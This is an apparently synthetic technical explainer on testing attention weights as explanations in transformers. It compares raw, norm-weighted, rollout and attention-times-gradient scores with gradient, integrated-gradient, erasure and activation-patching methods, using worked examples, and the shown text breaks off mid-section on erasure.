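# Attention-based explanations tested against gradients, erasure and activation patching

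## The question and the ideas it rests on

Attention-based explanation treats a neural network's attention weights as evidence of which parts of an input mattered for an output. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to one position in a text when it computes a result for another. The weights over a text add up to 1. The network computes them anyway, and they are easy to plot as a heat map, which researchers have done since attention first appeared in machine translation.

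Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) published an early attention map in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, using a network they trained to translate English into French. Each row of the map is a French word, each column is an English word, and each cell is shaded from black (weight 0) to white (weight 1). One of their sentences is "The agreement on the European Economic Area was signed in August 1992". French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", to *zone économique européenne*. The row for *zone* is bright under "Area", two words later than word-for-word order would predict, and in the next two rows the bright cell moves back one English word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted the bright cells as marking the English words "considered more important" for each French word.

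The map is persuasive because a bilingual reader would draw much the same one, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on "Area" when it produced *zone*. The vector the network stored for "Area" also summarised the surrounding words, so the bright cell may reflect "European Economic" as much as "Area" itself. The network could also use the French words it had already produced. Finding out whether it relied on "Area" requires an intervention, such as deleting the word and checking whether the network still produces *zone*. Researchers have devised several checks of this sort, which do not all measure the same thing.

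### The parts of a transformer

The 2014 network was recurrent, meaning it processed a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and built the transformer, a translation system in which attention alone carries information between words. Today's language models are based on it. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 in the original English–German model). It turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (512 numbers in the base version). A stack of layers then revises these vectors.

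Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how a transformer's layers revise a vector at each position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to mix information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately.

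From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query belongs to the position that will receive information. Keys and values belong to the positions that may supply it. For a receiving position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position j and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into shares:

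sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 over three words give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The heat map shows these attention weights, αᵢⱼ. The head uses them to form a weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values carry the content that the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves from there. A heat map of the weights shows only the source positions. If a position has a weight of 0.9 but a value vector close to zero, the head moves almost nothing from it.

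Heads differ in where their three vectors come from. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from one text. The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence with self-attention, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder applies self-attention to the words written so far, with the scores of later positions set to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. It also has encoder-decoder attention, where the queries come from the translation in progress and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The *zone* map is a precursor of encoder-decoder attention, since it relates words in one language to words in the other. Many later language models are decoder-only, so the prompt and the answer form one sequence, and only self-attention combines information from different positions.

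After the last layer, the network multiplies the final residual vector by an unembedding matrix to produce a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show that, because the design is additive, each logit is a sum with a term for every head, every feed-forward block and the original embedding. One can therefore ask how much a single head added to the logit of *zone*.

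Having several layers and heads makes attention maps harder to interpret. The 2014 network gave one map per sentence pair. The original transformer has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention block, which makes 144 maps: 48 within the source, 48 within the translation and 48 between them. These maps can disagree. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a German-to-English transformer translating *ein Schüler* that has written "a" and is about to write "student". Heads in its earlier layers put their weight on *ein*, which corresponds to the word just written, while heads in later layers put theirs on *Schüler*, which corresponds to the next word. "The brightest source word" is therefore ambiguous until someone chooses a layer and a head, or a rule for combining the maps.

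### Attribution, and two ways for it to be good

An attribution is a score for each input or component that measures how much it contributed to one output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from two broader terms. They treat interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure, and explanation as a category that also includes rules, examples and counterfactual cases. They argue that no attribution method is neutral, because each requires a prior choice about what to compare the input with, or what it means for a word to be absent. Two methods can therefore rank the same words differently even when both are calculated correctly.

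*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that language researchers often also use "attribution" to mean finding a document that supports a model's answer. A document can support an answer that the model produced without it, whereas the tests of attention concern what contributed to the model's output.

The idea that attention weights are attributions is a hypothesis. They look like attributions because each weight is a number attached to a position, and a larger number suggests a larger role. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, remark that researchers rarely stated this assumption openly, even as attention pictures became ubiquitous.

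Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two standards that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction.

They illustrate the difference with an invented system that helps people judge a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more sensible and trust the model more when they see them, so they do better at their task. The highlighting is useful, and on the correct answers it can look plausible, but it has no connection with the model's reasoning. Conversely, if a classifier of film reviews had picked up an accident of its training data and relied on the number of full stops, a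 heat map that highlighted the full stops would be faithful, even though most readers would think it was broken.

Which standard matters depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence. They would also keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them.

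### Tokens and components

Ferrando and colleagues distinguish input attribution, which scores how much each token of the text mattered, from component attribution, which does the same for parts of the network such as attention heads. Separate research communities developed around the two. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Zhang, Han and colleagues trace token scores to explainable AI and component scores to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what a network computes. They argue that both communities use much the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) under different names.

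Attention weights make it easy to confuse whether a token matters with whether a head matters, because each weight belongs to a head and points at a position. The two answers can differ. Suppose that two heads both copy the content of "Area" to the place where the network forms *zone*. Deleting "Area" from the sentence removes the content from both heads and may change the translation. Switching off one head may change nothing, because the other still delivers the content. An experimenter who tested the heads one at a time would then conclude that neither mattered, even though the token did. A head may also be indispensable when the position where it puts most of its weight contributes little, if the useful content comes from a position with a small weight and a long value vector.

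Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. By the upper layers, the residual stream at the position of "Area" contains information that earlier heads have moved there from other words. A large attention weight on that position in the fifth layer is therefore direct evidence about that layer's inputs, but only indirect evidence about the word itself.

### How a dispute led to benchmarks

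Vaswani and colleagues had hoped that self-attention might yield more interpretable models, and many researchers worked as if it had. In 2019 Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, challenged the use of attention as an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the challenge did not rule it out. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), one demand in the debate was that attention should agree with other measures of importance and also be exclusive, meaning that very different weights could not serve equally well as the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test relies on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Without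 an agreed definition, each paper used its own test. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that further refutations would help, because any explanation simplifies the model and a critic can always find an input where the simplification fails. They asked instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task. Measuring the degree of faithfulness calls for benchmarks in which several methods score the same inputs and are ranked by a common measure. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that whether attention serves as an explanation is still contested, and that the early studies dealt largely with encoder models that classify text rather than models that generate it.

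### Five kinds of right answer

A benchmark needs a standard of correctness, but nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Tests of attention have used five proxies: the change in output after removal, evidence known in advance, human word alignments, a student model's gain, and patching effects.

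In erasure, the most direct method, an experimenter removes or masks part of the input and records how the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses two erasure tests. The first replaces the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. The second keeps those tokens, replaces the others with zeros and measures how much of the probability remains. Good scores should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second. Erasure can mislead because words do not contribute independently. If a review contains "superb" twice, removing either copy may change little, even though the verdict depends on that word. A text full of blanks also differs from anything in the model's training, so part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input.

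Sometimes the designer of a task knows which part of the input contains the answer. If only one sentence of a passage gives the date that a question asks for, an explanation method passes when it ranks that sentence first. This test avoids altering the input, but it assumes that the model used the sentence, and a model that learned the date in training may not have used it.

In translation, bilingual annotators can mark which source word each translated word renders, and an experimenter can count how often the attention map disagrees with them. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this measures plausibility, since the annotations record what people think the model should do. Another phrase from Bahdanau and colleagues shows how plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. Their network rendered "the man" as *l'homme*. A strict alignment pairs *l'* with "the", but the choice between *le*, *la*,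 *les* and *l'* depends on the noun that follows. A network that used "man" to produce *l'* would be translating sensibly, and a faithful attention map would then disagree with the annotators.

A newer standard is how much a method's scores help another model. It draws on knowledge distillation, in which researchers train one network, the student, with help from another that has already learned the task, the teacher. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the teacher's attribution scores guide the student, and a method ranks higher the more the student improves. The objection to the punctuation-mark system partly applies here too. An improvement shows that the scores contain useful information, but they might not describe how the teacher works.

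The last standard, the patching effect, is the usual one for components. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another run and records how the output changes. For the treaty sentence, one might run the network on the original, then on a version with "Community" in place of "Area", for which the French would be *communauté*. A third run repeats the altered sentence but inserts one head's output from the original run. If the logit of *zone* recovers, that head carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Jantsch and colleagues note that the measurement includes effects that pass through later layers but requires a separate run for every component. The result also depends on how the two sentences differ. A head that carried only the noun's gender would show no effect here, because *zone* and *communauté* are both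 feminine.

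## Four ways to score tokens from attention

Before researchers can test attention as an explanation, they have to reduce it to one score per token. The text encoder BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 attention matrices for a single input. Raw attention uses the weights unchanged. Norm-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales, and rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. A hybrid score multiplies each weight by its gradient.

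### Raw attention and the choices it hides

An attention matrix has a row for every receiving position and a column for every supplying position. For text classifiers, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, listed ways to turn a stack of these matrices into one score per token. A researcher can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, and then do the same with the layers. Researchers then usually take the row of the classification token, a special token at the start of the input whose final vector feeds the classifier. They can instead take that token's column, or the mean or maximum of every column. With H heads per layer and M layers, this makes (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible sets of scores, or 784 for BERT-base. In a decoder-only model, the natural choice is the row of the last position, where the network predicts the next token.

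Mylonas and colleagues also looked for the combination that best matched human-marked evidence on each input. Averaging was most often the best option, but it was best on only 36% of inputs for layers and 27% for heads. The classification token's row was best on 43%. These figures concern plausibility, since people marked the evidence, but they show how much a word's "attention score" depends on how it is computed.

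The choice between averaging attention heads and taking their maximum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The average puts the middle word first (0.4 against 0.3), and the maximum puts it last (0.4 against 0.6). Neither score can be negative, so neither shows whether a word counts for or against a prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example from sentiment analysis in which every method tested gave the word "questionable" a score of large magnitude, but only the signed scores showed that it counted against a positive verdict.

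### Norm-weighted attention

Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying a head's output matrix to each value vector before adding them up gives the same result as applying it to their weighted sum. Kobayashi and colleagues use this to write the head's output at position i as a sum with one term per supplying position:

f(xⱼ) = (xⱼWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j, Wᵥ and bᵥ turn it into a value vector, and Wₒ is the output matrix. The norm-weighted score of position j is the length of its term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 scores 0.45, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a length of 8 scores 0.8. To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the terms of all its heads before measuring the length, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel out, whereas averaging the heads' weights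 would count both.

If every transformed vector in a head had the same length, the correction would never change a ranking. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 across heads. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

A 22% spread would reorder only tokens whose weights were already close. Which tokens have short vectors matters more. For the separator token, which marks the end of each passage, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). It was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. The correction therefore mainly lowers the ranking of special tokens and punctuation, which are often the brightest cells in a raw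 heat map.

This score is also lower for common words. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT's heads take less from common words, which a heat map of the attention weights does not show.

### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but passes on little content. A network might need one because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no position has anything useful to supply, so the head has to put its weight somewhere harmless. Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 that attention to the separator was a "no-op" of this kind, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there support this proposal.

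If the sink's vector is exactly zero, the head's output equals the average it would have formed over the other tokens, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this factor as an implicit gate. A sink weight of 0.95 reduces the output to 5% of that average. This is still roughly true when the vector is short but not zero, because a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists reports of short sink values beyond BERT, in vision transformers and in the language models Llama and OLMo.

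Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that a head has little room to produce almost no output by attending to a long vector and cancelling it with the others. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no vector is longer than V, then the sink's vector can be no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). For a sink weight of 0.95, a longest vector of 10 and an output of at most 0.1, the limit is about 0.63.

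Some positions that look like sinks do pass on content, however. In vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, Fesser and colleagues found heads that concentrate attention on one position whose value vector has ordinary length, and so add nearly the same update to every position. They call this broadcasting. Setting the value vector to zero at broadcasting sinks substantially changed the network's final patch representations, but doing so at no-op sinks changed them very little. Both kinds appear as a bright column in a heat map of the attention weights, but norm-weighted attention dims only the no-op columns.

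A sink's effect also depends on the direction of its value vectors, not just their length. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token, which is the sink, has short value vectors that point somewhat against those of the other tokens (a cosine of about −0.2, where the others have about +0.2 with each other). Shrinking the sink's vectors further steadily worsened the model's predictions, which should not have happened if the sink were only a place to dump attention. They infer that the sink cancels a drift that many small attention weights would otherwise build up.

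Their own score, the contribution weight, multiplies the norm-weighted score by the cosine between the transformed vector and the layer's output, then divides by the output's length. The scores add up to 1, and a token whose transformed vector points against the output gets a negative score. They tested the scores by removing tokens other than the sinks in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Norm-weighted attention identified the important tokens better than raw attention did, and the contribution weight improved on norm-weighted attention by a larger margin.

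### Rollout

The scores so far describe one layer at a time, although the vectors in the upper layers already mix content from several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised rollout to trace such mixtures back to the input. They start from a simplified layer that adds an attention-weighted mixture to the vectors already in the residual stream, turning X into X + AX, or (A + I)X. A is the layer's attention matrix averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I stands for the residual path. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again, and the rollout matrix R is the product over all L layers:

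Âₗ = (Aₗ + I) / 2

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁

In this example, a two-layer classifier reads "not good" with a classification token C in front. The table gives invented attention matrices row by row, and the three numbers in each cell are the shares of attention on C, "not" and "good".

| Receiving position | A₁ | Â₁ | A₂ | Â₂ | R = Â₂Â₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.42 |
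| "not" | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.06, 0.61, 0.33 |
| "good" | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.06, 0.43, 0.51 |

In the second layer, C gives "not" a weight of zero, so a map of the last layer would suggest that the classifier ignored the negation. Rollout gives "not" a share of 0.22. Each rollout entry is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, and here the sum is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.0 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4. The last term, 0.16, represents content from "not" that moved to the position of "good" in the first layer and then to C in the second.

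This result assumes that the residual path and the attention output contribute equally, but in a real layer either can be much larger. If the residual path supplied 90% of each vector in the example, the share of "not" would fall from 0.22 to about 0.02 and that of "good" from 0.42 to 0.13. Rollout also treats every value vector as equally long and pointing the same way, so it counts a sink's weight in full and passes it on to the next layer. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and normalisation. Its calculation does not involve any particular output, so it gives the same scores whether one asks why the classifier answered "negative" or why it did not answer "positive".

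The rows of a rollout matrix can also grow more alike with depth, and once they are nearly identical, a token's score hardly depends on which position is being explained. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measure how different the rows are by taking half the largest total difference between any two of them. In the worked example, this falls from 0.6 after one layer to 0.39 after two. The rows also grew more alike with depth in the transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They therefore present rollout as a description of how attention mixes positions and warn against reading it as a faithful attribution.

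Abnar and Zuidema designed and tested rollout on encoders, but warned that in a decoder it would favour early tokens. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so any attention that reaches it as the layers' weights are multiplied stays there. They suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Their variant, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from a position back to each input token, which takes much more computation.

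Rollout is still used for vision transformers. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it instead of last-layer attention or an average of the layers because those two methods treat each layer independently.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

None of these scores depends on which output is being explained. A gradient does, because it is the rate at which a chosen output score s, such as the logit of "negative", changes as some quantity inside the network changes. The hybrid score is αᵢⱼ × ∂s/∂αᵢⱼ, the attention weight times the gradient of s with respect to that weight.

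The head's output yᵢ is the sum of the terms αᵢⱼf(xⱼ), so the gradient of s with respect to αᵢⱼ is the dot product gᵢ · f(xⱼ), where gᵢ is the gradient of s with respect to yᵢ. The score is therefore αᵢⱼ(gᵢ · f(xⱼ)). Like norm-weighted attention, it uses the transformed vector f(xⱼ), but it measures how far that vector points in the direction that raises s. A long vector at right angles to that direction scores zero, and one that points against it scores below zero. Choosing a different output to explain changes gᵢ and therefore the scores.

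In the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, these scores add up exactly to the output. In a deeper network they are approximations, because the gradient describes only small changes to the attention weight. Raw attention can mislead even in the one-layer classifier. If the final linear layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the token's content contributes nothing to the output, however large its attention weight.

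Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether the scores had the right sign. They removed the token with the largest absolute score and counted a violation if the model's confidence moved in the opposite direction from the one the sign implied. Raw attention scores are always positive, so they fail whenever removing the top token makes the model more confident. That happened in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying by the gradient cut the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

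Liu and colleagues then separated the gradient's sign from its size. The Yelp rate was 16% with the sign alone and 15% with the absolute value alone, even though the absolute-value scores are all positive again. The gradient must therefore also help by changing which token ranks first. The hybrid did worse on transformers than on simpler attention models. In a separate experiment, violations generally became more frequent as Liu and colleagues added layers.

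Attention times gradient still leaves out part of a token's influence. A token affects the output through its value vector and also through its key, which helps set the attention weights. When Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient of their classifier with respect to a token's embedding, the effect through the key appears as a separate term. Attention times gradient has no such term because it does not include how the weights depend on the key.

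| Score | Formula for position j, seen from position i | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | αᵢⱼ | Value vectors, the residual path, feed-forward networks, mixing in earlier layers, the chosen output and the sign of the effect |
| Norm-weighted attention | αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖ | The direction of the transformed vector, the residual path, feed-forward networks, mixing in earlier layers, the chosen output and the sign of the effect |
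| Rollout | Row i, column j of the product of (Aₗ + I)/2 | Value vectors, differences between heads, the true size of the residual path, feed-forward networks, the chosen output and the sign of the effect |
| Attention times gradient | αᵢⱼ × ∂s/∂αᵢⱼ | The token's part in setting the weights, content that bypasses the head, mixing in earlier layers and the effect of large changes |

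## Scoring tokens by gradients, erasure and patching

Gradients, erasure and activation patching all measure how a network's output responds to a change. Gradients use a tiny change, erasure removes a token, and patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Researchers test attention against all three, but these methods can disagree with one another even in an attention head small enough to work out by hand.

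### A head with three tokens

The head in this example reads three tokens and produces a vector with two coordinates. The output to explain is the first coordinate, which could be a score for "positive" in a review classifier. The second coordinate has no effect on that score.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
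| 1 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (0, 3) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.27, 0.60), so the output is 0.27. Token 1 ranks highest by raw attention, but it behaves like an attention sink, with most of the weight and almost no content. Token 2 ranks highest by the norm-weighted score of Kobayashi and colleagues, which includes everything the head moves, even content in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Token 3 ranks highest in the contribution column, which gives the first coordinate of each weighted value. Attention times gradient gives the same three numbers as the contribution column, because the gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is the first coordinate of that token's value.

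### Gradient times input

The gradient of an output score s with respect to a token's embedding has one entry per coordinate. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the coordinate itself and adds up the products:

GIⱼ = xⱼ · ∂s/∂xⱼ

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, derived this score by representing each source word as a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 for that word and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to the entry set to 1 equals the dot product above. They contrasted this score with an older formula that averaged the absolute values of the gradient, which left out both the embedding and the sign. They used gradients because a translation system computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word, so the weights cannot depend on that choice.

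*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient times input also approximates erasure, because it is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the vector became zero. The estimate extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line to zero, so it is exact for a linear network but can be far off for a nonlinear one.

Suppose first that the attention weights in the three-token head are constants and the value vectors are the inputs. The gradient with respect to token j's value vector is then (αⱼ, 0), and its length is the attention weight. Plain gradients therefore reproduce the raw attention map, in which token 1 scores highest. Multiplying each gradient by its value vector gives 0.07, 0 and 0.20, so token 3 scores highest.

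In a real transformer the weights are not constants, because a token's embedding determines its key as well as its value. The weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 could come from scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 before the softmax. Write cⱼ for the first coordinate of token j's value and y for the output. If the query stays fixed and the head has no bias terms, gradient times input becomes

GIⱼ = αⱼcⱼ + sⱼαⱼ(cⱼ − y)

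where sⱼ is the score of token j. The added term is the effect through the key. It is negative for token 1, since a closer match with the sink would draw weight away from token 3. The three results are −0.16, −0.04 and 0.20. They add up to about 0.001, although the output is 0.27.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that this happens in attention heads generally. Under simplifying assumptions, the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors the head reads, which counts twice because it enters through both the keys and the query. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, causes a worse failure. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores of its inputs sum to nearly zero.

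To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants when computing the gradient, which requires a small code change and no extra computation. In the three-token head, this restores the scores to 0.07, 0 and 0.20. The scores now account for the whole output, but they leave out any influence a token has by attracting or diverting attention. The position that supplies the query therefore gets no credit for determining where the head attends.

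### SmoothGrad

A gradient describes the network at a single point, and the slope there may be unrepresentative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that an image classifier's gradients fluctuated sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SGⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂s/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x + εₖ

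Each εₖ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, so their results support these settings more for legibility than for faithfulness. For text, Ding and colleagues add the noise to the word embeddings.

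Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a different model, one that returns the original model's average output over all the noisy inputs. SmoothGrad may therefore hide real but very local features of the original network along with the meaningless ones. Versions that average absolute values do not estimate this gradient.

With the weights constant, the three-token head has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad's noise makes no difference. The gradient lengths are still 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and multiplying by the values again gives the contributions. Smilkov and colleagues consider this multiplication sensible when importance means a feature's contribution to a total, as in a linear model. However, a feature with value zero then always scores zero. If black pixels are coded as 0, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white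 background will produce a map in which the ball is missing.

### Integrated gradients

Averaging gradients over nearby inputs does not help when the function is flat around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

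Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. The score of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

and a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

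In general, the scores add up to s(x) − s(x′), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. This property is called completeness, and one can use it to check the arithmetic. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, but their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly non-linear.

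Completeness fixes the total of the scores, but how that total is divided among the tokens depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. From (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature changes along the path. Each answer is correct for its baseline. Gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1 here, and so does removing one feature at a time, so the scores from either method add up to twice the actual output.

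For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, although no real word has such an embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation system, they kept the start and end markers and set the embeddings of all other tokens to zero.

In the three-token head, integrated gradients with fixed weights and a baseline of zero values again gives 0.07, 0 and 0.20, since the gradient is constant along the path. The result changes if the path starts from zero embeddings and the weights can vary. At that baseline all three softmax scores are zero, so each token has a weight of one third, and the weights shift towards token 1 as the embeddings grow. With the softmax scores given earlier, the attributions are about −0.10, −0.04 and 0.41. They sum to 0.27,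 as completeness requires, whereas those from gradient times input summed to almost zero. Token 1's attribution is still negative because its growing share of attention reduces token 3's contribution.

### Erasure

Erasure removes tokens and measures the resulting change in the output, which gradients only approximate. The change from removing a single token is that token's leave-one-out effect.

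Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language networks by erasing single coordinates of a word vector, hidden units or whole words. They scored a word by the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label. If removing the word lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the negative log-probability rises from 0.11 to 0.69, and the score is about 5.6. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the strongest of their three sentiment classifiers and 3.3 in the weakest. They attributed such gaps to the stronger network's ability to focus on sentiment words. Some of the gap may come from the measure, which divides by a very small number whenever the model is confident.

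A word's score can also be negative, which means the model does better without it. In a film review whose correct label was negative, the reviewer called the film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and erasing "revelatory" improved the classifier's prediction. Li and colleagues also trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change the classifier's decision, which can reveal groups of words that matter only together.

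An experimenter has to decide what removal means. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five options:

- deleting the token, which shortens the text and moves every later token forward
- replacing it with a special mask token, which keeps the other tokens in place
- replacing its embedding with zeros
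- blocking attention to it with the network's attention mask
- averaging the model's predictions over words that could plausibly fill the gap

Different ways of erasing a token can give different results, partly because each makes the input differ from the training data in a different way. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three methods: deletion, replacement with the mask token, and blocked attention.

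Blocking attention can itself mean two things. If the experimenter sets the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights as they were. In the three-token head, blocking before the softmax is the same as deletion, and the output without token j is

(y − αⱼcⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

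Without token 1 the output rises from 0.27 to 0.667, because the weight of token 3 grows from 0.10 to 0.33. Without token 2 it rises to 0.3375, and without token 3 it falls to 0.078. Removing the sink therefore has the largest absolute effect, about 0.40 compared with 0.19 for token 3, although the sink carries almost no content. Subtracting the new output from the old one and rearranging gives

leave-one-out effect of j = αⱼ(cⱼ − y) / (1 − αⱼ)

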